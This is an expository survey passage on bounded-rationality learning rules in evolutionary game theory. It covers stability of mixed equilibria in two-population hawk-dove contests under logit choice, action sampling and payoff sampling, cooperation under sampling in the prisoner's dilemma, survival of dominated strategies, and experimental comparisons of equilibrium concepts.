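$$\begin{pmatrix}-1 & w'(p)\\ w'(p) & -1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $-1\pm w'(p)$. The slope $w'$ is negative, because more hawks in the other population make newcomers less willing to play hawk. The mixture attracts nearby states if the size of this slope is below 1 and repels them if it is above 1.

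In the replicator equation for purely cross-population games, the diagonal entries of the Jacobian were zero at a mixed equilibrium, and no mixture could be asymptotically stable. Here they are −1 because individuals leave at random, so when hawks are unusually common, more of those who leave are hawks. This pulls the population back towards the mixture, but the pull can be overcome if newcomers respond sharply enough to the other population.

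### Noisy best replies

Under *logit choice*, the rule that Martínez Martínez fitted to laboratory data, newcomers know the payoffs but make mistakes. With noise level $\eta$, the inverse of the responsiveness $\beta$ in that model, the standard hawk-dove example becomes

$$\dot s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(6-9r)/\eta}}-s,\qquad \dot r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(6-9s)/\eta}}-r.$$

At the symmetric state, the size of the response slope is $9p(1-p)/\eta$, which gives the following outcomes:

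| Noise η | Hawks at the symmetric state | Size of the slope | Stable hawk shares in the two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 5.2 | nearly 100% and under 0.1% |
| 1 | 61% | 2.1 | 99.6% and 5% |
| 2 | 59% | 1.09 | 81% and 34% |
| 3 | 57% | 0.73 | 57% and 57% |

The slope reaches 1 at $\eta\approx2.19$. Below that level the populations separate, though less completely as noise increases, and above it both stay mixed.

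A noise level of 2.19 is very high, because about 20 percent of newcomers would play hawk against a population of only hawks, even though the payoff there is 0 for hawk and 3 for dove. Martínez Martínez's best single estimate corresponds to $\eta\approx0.4$, so mistakes of this kind alone are unlikely to keep two populations mixed.

In matching pennies, by contrast, any amount of logit noise makes the equilibrium stable. One population's response slopes up and the other's slopes down, so with payoffs of 1 and −1 the eigenvalues are $-1\pm i/\eta$. The populations spiral in to the equilibrium, whereas under the replicator equation they follow closed loops around it. More generally, both the form and the amount of noise can affect whether noisy best replies settle at a mixed equilibrium. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) identifies a class of equilibria, called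 uniformly stable, that are locally stable under every smooth form of noise in a broad family.

### Small samples of opponents

Newcomers may also respond optimally to limited information. Under *action sampling*, each newcomer observes $k$ random members of the other population and plays the best reply to that sample. In the standard example, hawk is the best reply if fewer than two thirds of the sample are hawks.

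With $k=1$, a newcomer plays hawk after seeing a dove and dove after seeing a hawk, so $w(r)=1-r$. The two hawk shares change until $s+r=1$, but the gap between them stays constant.

With $k=2$, only a sample of two hawks makes a newcomer play dove, so $w(r)=1-r^2$. With $k=3$, two hawks in the sample leave the strategies exactly tied, and the formula depends on what newcomers do in a tie:

| Sample size | Probability of playing hawk | Hawks at the symmetric state | Size of the slope |
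|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1-r$ | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | $1-r^2$ | 62% | 1.24 |
| 3, dove in a tie | $1-3r^2+2r^3$ | 50% | 1.5 |
| 3, hawk in a tie | $1-r^3$ | 68% | 1.40 |

For samples of two or three, the slope exceeds 1 and the mixture is unstable. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025) proved in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* that this holds whenever all members of a population have the same sample size of at least 2, even if the sample size differs between the two populations.

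Their theorem is about coordination games, but it also covers hawk-dove contests if the two populations' strategies are given opposite labels. Let "A" mean dove in the first population and hawk in the second, and let "B" mean the reverse. The populations then make matching choices when one plays hawk and the other plays dove. With the standard payoffs, the first population gains 3 from matching on A and 6 from matching on B, while the second gains 6 and 3. Best replies depend only on these payoff differences, so the game is of the same type as the choice between opera and movies.

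A newcomer's probability of playing hawk falls from 1 to 0 as the share of hawks in the other population rises from 0 to 1, so the slope has an average size of 1. When all samples have the same size, the slope is steepest in a single region. Equal samples fail because the mixture lies close enough to that region for the slope at the mixture to exceed 1 in size.

Sampling and noise can also reinforce each other. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) studies individuals who see a finite sample and respond to it with logit noise. In the standard hawk-dove example with samples of two, the mixture becomes stable once the noise level reaches about 1.2, compared with 2.19 when newcomers know the exact hawk share.

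### Unequal samples

The results change when some members of each population know much more than others. Suppose that 60 percent of newcomers in the standard example see one opponent and the other 40 percent know the exact hawk share. If 62.5 percent of each population are hawks, the informed newcomers all play hawk, because the share is below two thirds. Of the uninformed, 37.5 percent see a dove and play hawk. The hawk share among newcomers is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.625, so both populations stay at 62.5 percent hawks.

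The state in which both populations have the same hawk share is stable. A small change in the hawk share doesn't alter what informed newcomers do, and uninformed newcomers respond with a slope of only 0.6, so a gap between the two populations shrinks at rate 0.4. The two states in which the populations split are also stable, so the outcome depends on the starting state.

When some newcomers take small samples and others take large ones, the response curve has two steep regions with a flatter stretch between them, and the Nash mixture can lie on the flatter stretch. Arigapudi and colleagues (2025) show that this happens for a wide range of sample sizes. One of their examples, translated into hawk-dove terms, has an injury cost 21 times the value of the resource. Half of the newcomers observe three opponents and half observe a thousand. The Nash mixture has 5 percent hawks, but there is a stable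 state in which each population has 23 percent. In that state, the newcomers who observe a thousand opponents always play dove, and 46 percent of those who observe three play hawk because they happened to see only doves.

Mixing can also be common when the resource's value is nearly as large as the loss from an injury. In an example from the 2022 paper by Arigapudi and colleagues, the value is 95 percent of the loss, 30 percent of newcomers observe two opponents, and 70 percent observe fifty. About 88 percent of all starting states then lead to the mixture.

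Small samples can even destroy the splits. Suppose the resource is worth a quarter of the injury cost, and the first population consists almost entirely of hawks and the second of doves. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the small share of doves in the first population and $\varepsilon_2$ the small share of hawks in the second. A newcomer with a sample of $k$ sees one of the rare opponents with probability of about $k$ times their share. In the first population, one hawk in a sample of up to four is enough to make dove at least as good. In the second, one dove makes hawk the better reply only for newcomers with a sample of one. If 75 percent of newcomers have samples of one and 25 percent have samples of three, then

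$$\dot\varepsilon_1\approx1.5\,\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1,\qquad \dot\varepsilon_2\approx0.75\,\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2.$$

The product 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 exceeds 1, so the rare strategies spread and the split does not last. Both populations end up with about 45 percent hawks. If the larger samples contain two opponents instead of three, the product is 1.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.94 and the split is stable. Better information for a quarter of the newcomers can thus make the split unstable, because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare opponent.

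These mixtures are not Nash equilibria, since the poorly informed often choose the worse strategy. Arigapudi and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why such people don't collect more information or disappear. Inexperienced people keep arriving, such as first-time house buyers who bargain with professional investors, and people tend to trust small samples too much. The first reason explains why differences in information would last even if everyone eventually learns. The second requires people to keep the bias even though it lowers their payoffs.

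Some evidence suggests people rely on modest samples. Arigapudi and colleagues (2025) cite a reanalysis of two-player experiments by Brunner, Camerer and Goeree in which sample sizes of 3 to 12 fitted best. They also cite wholesale used-car auctions, where about 35 percent of the negotiations held after the highest bid falls below the seller's reserve price fail. This failure rate is consistent with stable mixing, but the auction data don't show how much each trader knew.

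Differences in the learning rule itself can have similar effects. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* describes games in which a population using a blend of two learning rules almost always reaches an equilibrium that it would almost never reach using either rule alone. Even a very small chance of using the second rule can change the outcome. Predicting the behavior of a mixed group from an average individual can therefore be misleading.

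### Trying out both strategies

People who know neither the payoff table nor what their opponents do can use *payoff sampling*, in which a newcomer tries each strategy $k$ times, each time against a new opponent, and keeps the one with the higher average payoff.

With $k=1$ in the standard example, a newcomer keeps hawk exactly when the hawk trial met a dove, so the result is the same as with one observed opponent. With $k=2$, two hawk trials earn 0, 15 or 30 in total, and two dove trials earn 6, 12 or 18. Hawk wins if both hawk trials met doves. It also wins if one did, unless both dove trials met doves too. Writing $q=1-r$ for the share of doves in the other population, the probability of playing hawk is

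$$w=q^2+2q(1-q)(1-q^2).$$

The symmetric state has about 58 percent hawks and a slope of magnitude 0.69, so the mixture is stable even though all samples are equal.

Both splits are unstable. Suppose a few doves appear in the hawk population. A newcomer to the dove population tries hawk twice, so it has two chances to meet one of them. Meeting one dove earns 15, while two dove trials against hawks earn 6. In the hawk population, meeting one rare hawk reduces a newcomer's total from two hawk trials from 30 to 15, which is less than the 18 from two dove trials. The share of newcomers who adopt the rare strategy in each population is therefore about twice the rare strategy's share in the other population, and small deviations from the split grow at rate 1. Two populations that start almost completely separated return to the mixture, whereas every monotone rule predicts the opposite.

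This is because the choice now depends on luck in two separate sets of trials, which makes the response to the other population more gradual. Arigapudi and colleagues proved that if the resource is worth almost as much as an injury costs, the mixture is stable whenever the two sets are the same size and have fewer than 20 trials each. With 20 or more trials in each set, the average payoffs are so accurate that the response becomes too steep for the mixture to be stable.

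The proof assumes that hawk wins if its trials met more than half as many doves as the dove trials did. This is correct only when the value of the resource is more than $1-1/k$ times the injury cost. In the standard example, the value is 2/3 of the cost, which is exactly the limit at $k=3$. The mixture is then stable if newcomers choose hawk after a tie, with a slope of 0.62, but unstable if they choose dove, with a slope of 1.08.

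A numerical survey in the same paper covered 360 combinations of payoffs and sample sizes for each kind of sampling. With action sampling, 90 percent led to the splits and 10 percent to the symmetric mixture. With payoff sampling, the shares were about 50 and 40 percent. These percentages depend on which combinations the survey included, but the kind of information seems to matter at least as much as the amount. An experiment in which players see only their own encounters could therefore end in a split or in the symmetric mixture, depending on whether they base their choices on their opponents' behaviour or on their own past earnings.

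### Why defection can become unstable

Payoff sampling also changes the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0. A defector earns $1+g$ against a cooperator, who gets $-\ell$. Defection is always better, so the replicator equation leads to a population of defectors.

With one trial of each strategy, defection still takes over. A newcomer cooperates only if it met a cooperator when it tried cooperating and a defector when it tried defecting. If the share of cooperators is $p$, this happens with probability $p(1-p)$, which is less than $p$.

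*Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2021) reports a different result for two or more trials. When cooperators are very rare, a newcomer meets one in the $k$ trials of cooperation with probability about $kp$. Those trials then earn $1-(k-1)\ell$ in total, compared with 0 for defection. If $\ell$ is below $1/(k-1)$, cooperation looks better, and its share grows at rate $k-1$. If $g$ is also below this limit, the population approaches a stable state with between 28 percent (for two trials) and 50 percent cooperators.

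Newcomers in this model cooperate because they mistake the luck of meeting a cooperator for a merit of the strategy. No individual in the model wants to be kind or expects a reward for cooperating.

The 2021 paper compares these figures with Mengel's survey of 29 laboratory sessions, in which 37 percent of choices were cooperative on average. Cooperation fell as $\ell$ rose but did not depend on $g$, which broadly fits the model. But noisy choice or a concern for fairness can also explain the average. Laboratory players usually know the payoff table, so a better test would hide it and let them learn from their earnings.

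### Which conclusions survive a change of rule?

The following table compares the rules. A *strictly dominated* strategy always earns less than some other strategy, as cooperation does in the prisoner's dilemma. Under Smith's 1984 rule, individuals compare their payoff with that of every other strategy, including unused strategies, and switch to better ones at a rate equal to the difference in payoff.

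| Revision rule | Strict equilibria | Strictly dominated strategies | Mixture in two-population hawk-dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| proportional copying | stable | disappear | unstable |
| exact best reply | stable | disappear | unstable |
| Smith's rule | stable | can survive | unstable |
| logit choice with little noise | shift slightly but remain stable | remain rare | unstable |
| best reply to a sample | can lose stability | disappear | can be stable with unequal samples |
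| trying out each strategy | can lose stability | can survive | can be stable |

Strict equilibria are stable under every rule in the table that uses accurate payoffs. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2016) extends this result, and the elimination of dominated strategies, to a wide class of rules based on accumulated payoffs.

Sampling can make strict equilibria unstable even when everyone has the same sample size. Suppose that coordinating on A gives a payoff of 1.2, coordinating on B gives 1 and failing to coordinate gives 0. A newcomer who sees two opponents plays A if at least one of them does. If a share $p$ of the opponents play A, this happens with probability $1-(1-p)^2$, which exceeds $p$ when $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1. A therefore takes over from any initial state with some A players, even though everyone playing B is a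 strict equilibrium.

Oprea and colleagues showed that the hawk-dove mixture is unstable under all monotone rules. The behaviour of matching pennies depends much more on the rule, since its equilibrium is a centre under proportional copying but asymptotically stable under logit choice.

Even the elimination of dominated strategies, which seems the safest of the three conclusions, depends on how people find new strategies. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, proved that elimination occurs under a class of dynamics that includes some based on copying. Hofbauer and Sandholm then used a game in which the population never settles to show that the result fails for a large class of other rules.

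Hofbauer and Sandholm first consider a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss subtracts more from a player's payoff than a win adds. Under Smith's rule the population cycles. They then add a fourth strategy, a "twin" with the same payoffs as scissors. Whenever scissors is attractive, equal numbers of people switch to scissors and to the twin, even if almost nobody uses the twin. Users of the two strategies also leave them at the same rate. The rarer of the two therefore grows proportionally faster until their shares are equal.

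With a slightly lower payoff, the twin always earns less than scissors, but players still switch to it from rock or paper when those strategies are doing badly. If the reduction is small enough, the twin's share stays above some positive minimum from most starting states and repeatedly exceeds one sixth. Under proportional copying, the ratio of twins to scissors players would instead shrink at a constant rate until the twin disappeared.

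The general theorem covers every rule that meets four conditions:

- The speeds change continuously with payoffs and shares.
- Growth and payoffs are positively correlated whenever the population is moving.
- The population rests only at Nash equilibria.
- An unused strategy that is a best reply begins to spread.

A rule under which individuals nearly always copy others but occasionally adopt a new strategy directly can meet all four conditions. For every rule that meets them, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives. Hofbauer and Sandholm note that versions of this result hold for several populations.

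A strictly dominated strategy can survive under such a rule only while the population keeps changing. If the population settles down, it must settle at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody uses a strictly dominated strategy. People can also avoid a dominated strategy if they recognize it as dominated, though Hofbauer and Sandholm doubt that they always would in large games with many strategies.

Dominated strategies can also survive when individuals copy others. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) shows that some reasonable copying rules favour rare strategies, and others favour common ones, enough to offset a lower payoff. For example, if someone looks at several people and lists each strategy they use only once, a rare strategy counts as much as a common one on that list.

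## What is still unsettled about bounded rationality in these models?

When two populations play a hawk-dove contest, one ends up playing hawk and the other dove if people copy others in proportion to payoff differences. If people instead try each strategy a few times before choosing, both populations can keep playing a mix of the two. The prediction therefore depends on how people choose. The evidence rules out some of the possible rules, but more than one remains. It is also unclear why inaccurate rules last, whom they benefit and whether they make a system more stable.

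### Which rule do people use?

The largest test uses data from 864 players, which researchers later searched for cycles. In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, Selten and Chmura (2008) compared five predictions of how often each population uses each strategy in twelve games like matching pennies. Six of the games have a constant total payoff, and each is paired with another game that has the same payoff differences but some scope for cooperation. Players knew both sides' payoffs and saw their opponent's choice after every round.

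The predictions were Nash equilibrium and four alternatives:

- *Quantal response equilibrium* is the rest point of logit choice, with the same responsiveness in every game.
- *Action-sampling equilibrium* is the rest point of action sampling with seven observed choices.
- *Payoff-sampling equilibrium* is the rest point of payoff sampling with six trials of each strategy.
- *Impulse balance equilibrium* assumes that people lean towards whatever would have paid more in the last round, and that losses count double.

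One of the games shows how far the predictions can differ. Each cell gives the payoff to the first population and then to the second:

| | Second: left | Second: right |
|---|---|---|
| First: up | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| First: down | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

Let $p$ be the share of the first population playing up and $q$ the share of the second playing left. At the Nash equilibrium, $p=1/11$ and $q=10/11$. With samples of seven, a member of the first population plays up only if all seven observed actions are left, and a member of the second plays left only if none of the seven is up. So $p=q^7$ and $q=(1-p)^7$, which gives 5.7 percent up and 66.4 percent left. The players averaged 7.9 percent up and 69.0 percent left.

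For impulse balance, compare the payoffs that players forgo. Someone who plays up against right forgoes 10. Of this, 9 is a loss relative to the 9 that down guarantees, so the impulse towards down is 19. Someone who plays down against left forgoes only 1. In the second population the forgone payoffs are 10 and 1, without any losses. The impulses balance when

$$19\,p(1-q)=(1-p)\,q,\qquad 10\,pq=(1-p)(1-q),$$

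which gives 6.8 percent up and 58.0 percent left.

The mean squared distance between the Nash prediction and a group's behaviour was 0.032 over all twelve games, of which 0.006 came from differences between groups that played the same game. Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, then payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and Nash.

Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in a comment with the same title, corrected errors in the calculations and overturned most of that ranking. They found that Nash clearly fits worst, while the other four fit about equally well. The original quantal response predictions imply a responsiveness of about 8.7, so high that they nearly coincide with Nash, whereas none of the comment's estimates exceeds 3.62. With a responsiveness of 1, quantal response predicts about 4 percent up and 63 percent left in the game above, close to the sampling predictions.

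In their reply, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but not the conclusion that the four alternatives are indistinguishable. In a new significance test, both sampling concepts did better than quantal response over all games. Impulse balance did better than quantal response only in the non-constant-sum games.

The two sides also disagree about loss aversion. Brunner and colleagues reanalysed other experiments and found that the rival concepts outperform impulse balance once those concepts also include loss aversion. Selten and colleagues reply that this result comes from a single game, and that in their own data loss aversion makes both sampling concepts fit worse. They also object to fitting parameters after seeing the data. Across the data sets in the comment, the best sample size for action sampling ranged from 1 to 12, which is a serious weakness in a theory meant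 to predict behaviour in a new game. Quantal response has the same problem, although Friedman and Mauersberger note that it is often the benchmark for rival concepts.

There is strong evidence that Nash equilibrium does not describe average play, but only weak evidence for any particular replacement. The experiment used games like matching pennies, where logit choice and both kinds of sampling all have a stable mixture, so it can't show whether two populations would stay mixed in a hawk-dove contest.

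Experiments that hide information from players would better separate the competing explanations of their behavior. Action sampling and impulse balance require players to know their own payoff table and see what opponents did, while payoff sampling and logit choice can work from a player's own earnings alone. If play hardly changed when experimenters hid opponents' choices, action sampling and impulse balance would lose much of their support.

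### Why do poor rules persist?

Arigapudi and colleagues suggest several reasons why people who rely on small samples might neither learn nor disappear. Newcomers keep arriving, people are overconfident in small samples, and better data can be costly or hard to get, for instance because estate agents are biased.

The cost of exact information need not be large. In the earlier example, 60 percent of newcomers see one opponent, 40 percent know the exact hawk share, and both populations have 62.5 percent hawks. Hawk then earns 0.375 more than dove. The poorly informed play dove 62.5 percent of the time, so they lose 0.23 on average, about 4 percent of what a hawk earns. Exact information is worth no more than that to them, but it would be worth 0.75 if nobody had it. Because its value falls as more people acquire it, any cost between 0 and 0.75 can sustain a mixture of informed and uninformed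 people.

The cost of information explains why people remain ignorant, but not why they keep a rule that does worse than a simple habit. All the informed newcomers play hawk, so someone who always played hawk out of habit would earn just as much without paying for information.

Suppose that the habit of always playing hawk can spread. In each population, some members have this habit and the rest respond to one observed opponent. Behaviour adjusts quickly, while the rules themselves spread slowly according to the replicator equation. If half of each population has the habit, two thirds of each population play hawk and both rules have a payoff of 5. When the shares of the rules are fixed, this mixture is stable, and a gap between the two hawk shares shrinks at rate 0.5. But if the habit is slightly more common in the first population, that population has more hawks. This lowers the habit's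 payoff in the second population, so the habit declines there, which further raises its payoff in the first. On the slower timescale, the gap between the populations grows at rate 2, so selection among rules brings back the split that sampling had prevented.

Selection doesn't always favour more sophisticated rules. In *Evolution of Theories of Mind*, Mohlin (2012) studied types who reason different numbers of steps ahead and found that the less sophisticated can coexist with the more sophisticated. In a hawk-dove contest, for example, a one-step reasoner expects opponents to choose at random and plays hawk. A two-step reasoner expects opponents to play hawk and so plays dove, and a third step of reasoning leads back to hawk. A single population could consist of two thirds one-step reasoners and one third two-step reasoners, with equal payoffs.

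No theorem yet establishes which mixtures of rules remain stable when both sampling rules and fixed habits can enter. The example suggests that many stable mixtures between populations last only while selection on the rules is weak or newcomers keep reintroducing poor rules. Market data could test the second possibility. If newcomers are the reason, experienced traders should rarely make the mistakes that poor rules cause, and failed bargains should be more common where trader turnover is high.

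### Does the more rational population gain?

In a zero-sum game, a population can't gain from its own mistakes if its opponents always play a best reply, because their replies keep its payoff at or below the equilibrium level. In hawk-dove contests, however, mistakes can raise a population's payoff because they affect which side backs down.

Suppose that both populations use logit choice, with noise level 1 in the first and 6 in the second. The second chooses almost at random. The outcome depends on the value of the resource when the injury cost is 18:

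| Value of the resource | Hawks, precise population | Hawks, noisy population | Payoff, precise | Payoff, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (standard example) | 91% | 41% | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 9% | 59% | 1.0 | 4.0 |

In the first row, an even split of hawks and doves is timid, so precise opponents play hawk. In the second, the same split is dangerously aggressive, so they play dove. The noisy population then earns twice what each side would get at the symmetric Nash equilibrium. (The second row uses the original payoffs, without the constant 3 of the standard example.)

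Differences in information work the same way. In the standard example, if members of one population see a single opponent while the other population knows the exact hawk share, the two always separate into hawks and doves. The informed population becomes the hawks from about 76 percent of starting states. If the resource is worth 6, it becomes the doves from 76 percent of them. As in the Red King effect, the advantage changes sides when the injury cost is twice the value of the resource, and the reason is the same. Above that cost, more starting states have too many hawks in both populations than too few in both.

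This advantage goes to the population as a whole, while selection within it still favours precision. In the second row of the table, a member of the noisy population who reliably played hawk would earn 4.9 instead of 4.0. An experiment could blur or delay the display for one population and run both versions of the payoffs. The blurred population should lose in one version and win in the other. If it lost in both, people would be responding to the blur in some way that these rules omit, perhaps by becoming more cautious.

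### Does less rationality calm or unsettle a system?

Maitra, Paarporn and Eksin (2026), in *SIS Epidemic Containment under Game-theoretic Rational Learning*, found two ways in which it can help. In their model people catch a disease, recover without immunity and can catch it again. Let $I$ be the infected share and $x$ the share who keep their distance from others. With transmission rate β and recovery rate γ,

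$$\dot I=\beta(1-x)I(1-I)-\gamma I,\qquad \dot x=\frac{1}{1+e^{\sigma\Delta}}-x,$$

where $\Delta$ is the payoff advantage of not distancing and σ measures how strongly people respond to it. The advantage depends on both $x$ and $I$, and it is always positive when there is no disease.

In one example with transmission rate β = 0.75 and recovery rate γ = 0.45, the disease dies out only if at least 40 percent of people distance. Under the replicator equation, distancing disappears as the disease becomes rare, so the disease comes back. Under logit choice, some people distance by mistake, and they make fewer mistakes as the parameter σ rises. The disease-free state is stable as long as σ is below 1.69. At σ = 2.95, 35 percent distance and about 8 percent are infected. As σ grows without limit, the share who distance approaches zero and the share infected approaches 40 percent.

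The other example has an equilibrium in which half the people practice distancing and 20 percent are infected. With the payoffs that Maitra and colleagues chose, its eigenvalues under the replicator equation are about $0.013\pm0.29i$, so the system spirals away from it. In their simulation the oscillations continued, with an average of about 27 percent infected. Logit choice makes the equilibrium stable for σ below 14. In the linear test, random departures contribute −1, as in the earlier models of newcomers, the disease contributes −0.05, and the destabilizing response to payoffs contributes $0.075\sigma$. These terms sum to zero at σ = 14.

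The eradication result depends heavily on what mistaken people do. At σ = 0, people ignore the payoffs and exactly half of them distance, because the model gives the two options equal probability. If they distanced only 10 percent of the time, each case in the first example would initially cause 1.5 new ones, and the disease would spread. The oscillation finding depends less on this assumption, but it is also theoretical. Maitra and colleagues leave open a full comparison with the replicator equation.

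Limited information can also destabilize a strict equilibrium, as samples of two did in the earlier coordination game. Arigapudi and colleagues give a more general condition. If coordinating on A yields $u$ times the payoff of coordinating on B, with $u > 1$, the state in which everyone plays B is unstable when all samples have the same size $k$ and $2 \le k \le \lceil u \rceil$. When $u = 3$, for example, the state is unstable with samples of two or three.

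The slope of the response accounts for both effects. With exact best replies, behaviour doesn't change near a strict equilibrium and jumps at the mixed one. Sampling spreads the jump out, which makes the response gentler at the mixed equilibrium but steeper near the strict ones, because the response still has to go from 0 to 1. Logit noise can make the response gentler everywhere, but it also moves the rest points. A little noise may not be enough for the populations to settle. In three-player matching pennies, they settle only when the noise level exceeds 0.5.

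To predict whether a state is stable, we need to measure how much people near that state change their behaviour when others change theirs slightly. Whether people are rational is too coarse a question to tell us this. For an epidemic, we would estimate how distancing responds to small rises in infection, and how many people distance when they have no personal reason to.

### What if people cannot tell the populations apart?

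In the coupled model of Benndorf and colleagues, individuals use one strategy against both their own population and the other, which is called *action bundling*. People might instead choose separate strategies but expect the same behaviour from everyone. *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium* (Jehiel, 2005) contains a version of this idea for games with several moves. Players group similar situations into classes, know only the average behaviour in each class, and play a best reply to that average. The average must match what people actually do.

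The two kinds of bundling can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose that 60 percent of meetings are within a population, over a resource worth 12, and 40 percent are with the other population, over a resource worth 6. An injury costs 18 in both. The stable outcomes are:

| What people distinguish | Hawks in meetings within a population | Hawks in meetings between populations |
|---|---|---|
| both behaviour and strategy | 67% | all in one population, none in the other |
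| strategy only (analogy-based expectations) | all | none |
| neither (action bundling) | 53% | 53% |

In the middle row, people face hawks in 60 percent of their meetings overall and expect that share both at home and with strangers. At 60 percent, hawk is the better strategy for the larger resource and dove for the smaller one, so everyone plays hawk at home and dove with strangers. Both choices are mistakes, since playing dove at home and playing hawk with strangers would each earn 3 more.

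These mistakes can last only if people ignore their own earnings. At home they expect an average payoff of 6, including the constant 3, but receive 0. Anyone who compared the results of the two strategies would soon notice. So whether analogy-based expectations describe lasting behaviour again depends on whether people learn from what others do or from what they themselves earn.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that people pool situations when they have too many to follow. In *An Experiment on Learning in a Multiple Games Environment*, by Grimm and Mengel, participants played 100 rounds, each a game drawn at random from a set of two or six. Play generally reached the unique Nash equilibrium if there were two games, or if players saw a summary of their opponents' behaviour. With six games and no summary, it settled elsewhere. This supports bundling of some kind, but the games were not contests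 between populations. An experiment with the payoffs above would distinguish the explanations, because the predicted hawk share at home is 67, 100 or 53 percent, depending on the explanation.

People may also follow different decision rules while seeing only everyone's combined behaviour. *Multi-type random game dynamics* (Vyas, Das and colleagues, 2026) models people who arrive one at a time, look at the shares of all earlier choices, and choose once. Some maximize a payoff, some follow the majority, some avoid the crowd and some always prefer the same option.

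With two options and any finite number of types, the shares converge to a single point with probability 1, though behaviour may jump at that point. Suppose 60 percent of people avoid the crowd and 40 percent always choose A. The avoiders choose A when its share is below one half and B when it is above, so the share of A settles at one half. With three or more options, the shares can cycle. Suppose customers choose between a free queue, a cheap paid queue and an expensive one. If some customers compare the queues in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and others avoid crowds, cycles can occur even when the first group is a fairly small share of customers.

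Such cycles would be hard to observe. Each arrival changes the average of all past choices by less than the previous arrival did, so a cycle that takes 2.3 units of time in the equation requires the total number of arrivals to grow tenfold.

Vyas and colleagues also show that all the single-point limits they identify are equilibria, meaning that every type uses only options that are best by its own criterion. People who follow the crowd judge an option by how many people choose it, so an equilibrium in this sense need not be good for anyone. The results beyond the basic approximation also assume that these criteria are linear in the shares.

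The guarantee for two options depends on everyone responding to one combined share, which makes the state a single number that can't cycle. If two populations respond to each other separately, the state has two numbers, and exact best replies with different delays or memories could keep it from settling. A comparable theorem for two separate populations, each using several rules, would show whether mixing rules prevents cycles or whether cycles are absent only because people can't tell the populations apart.
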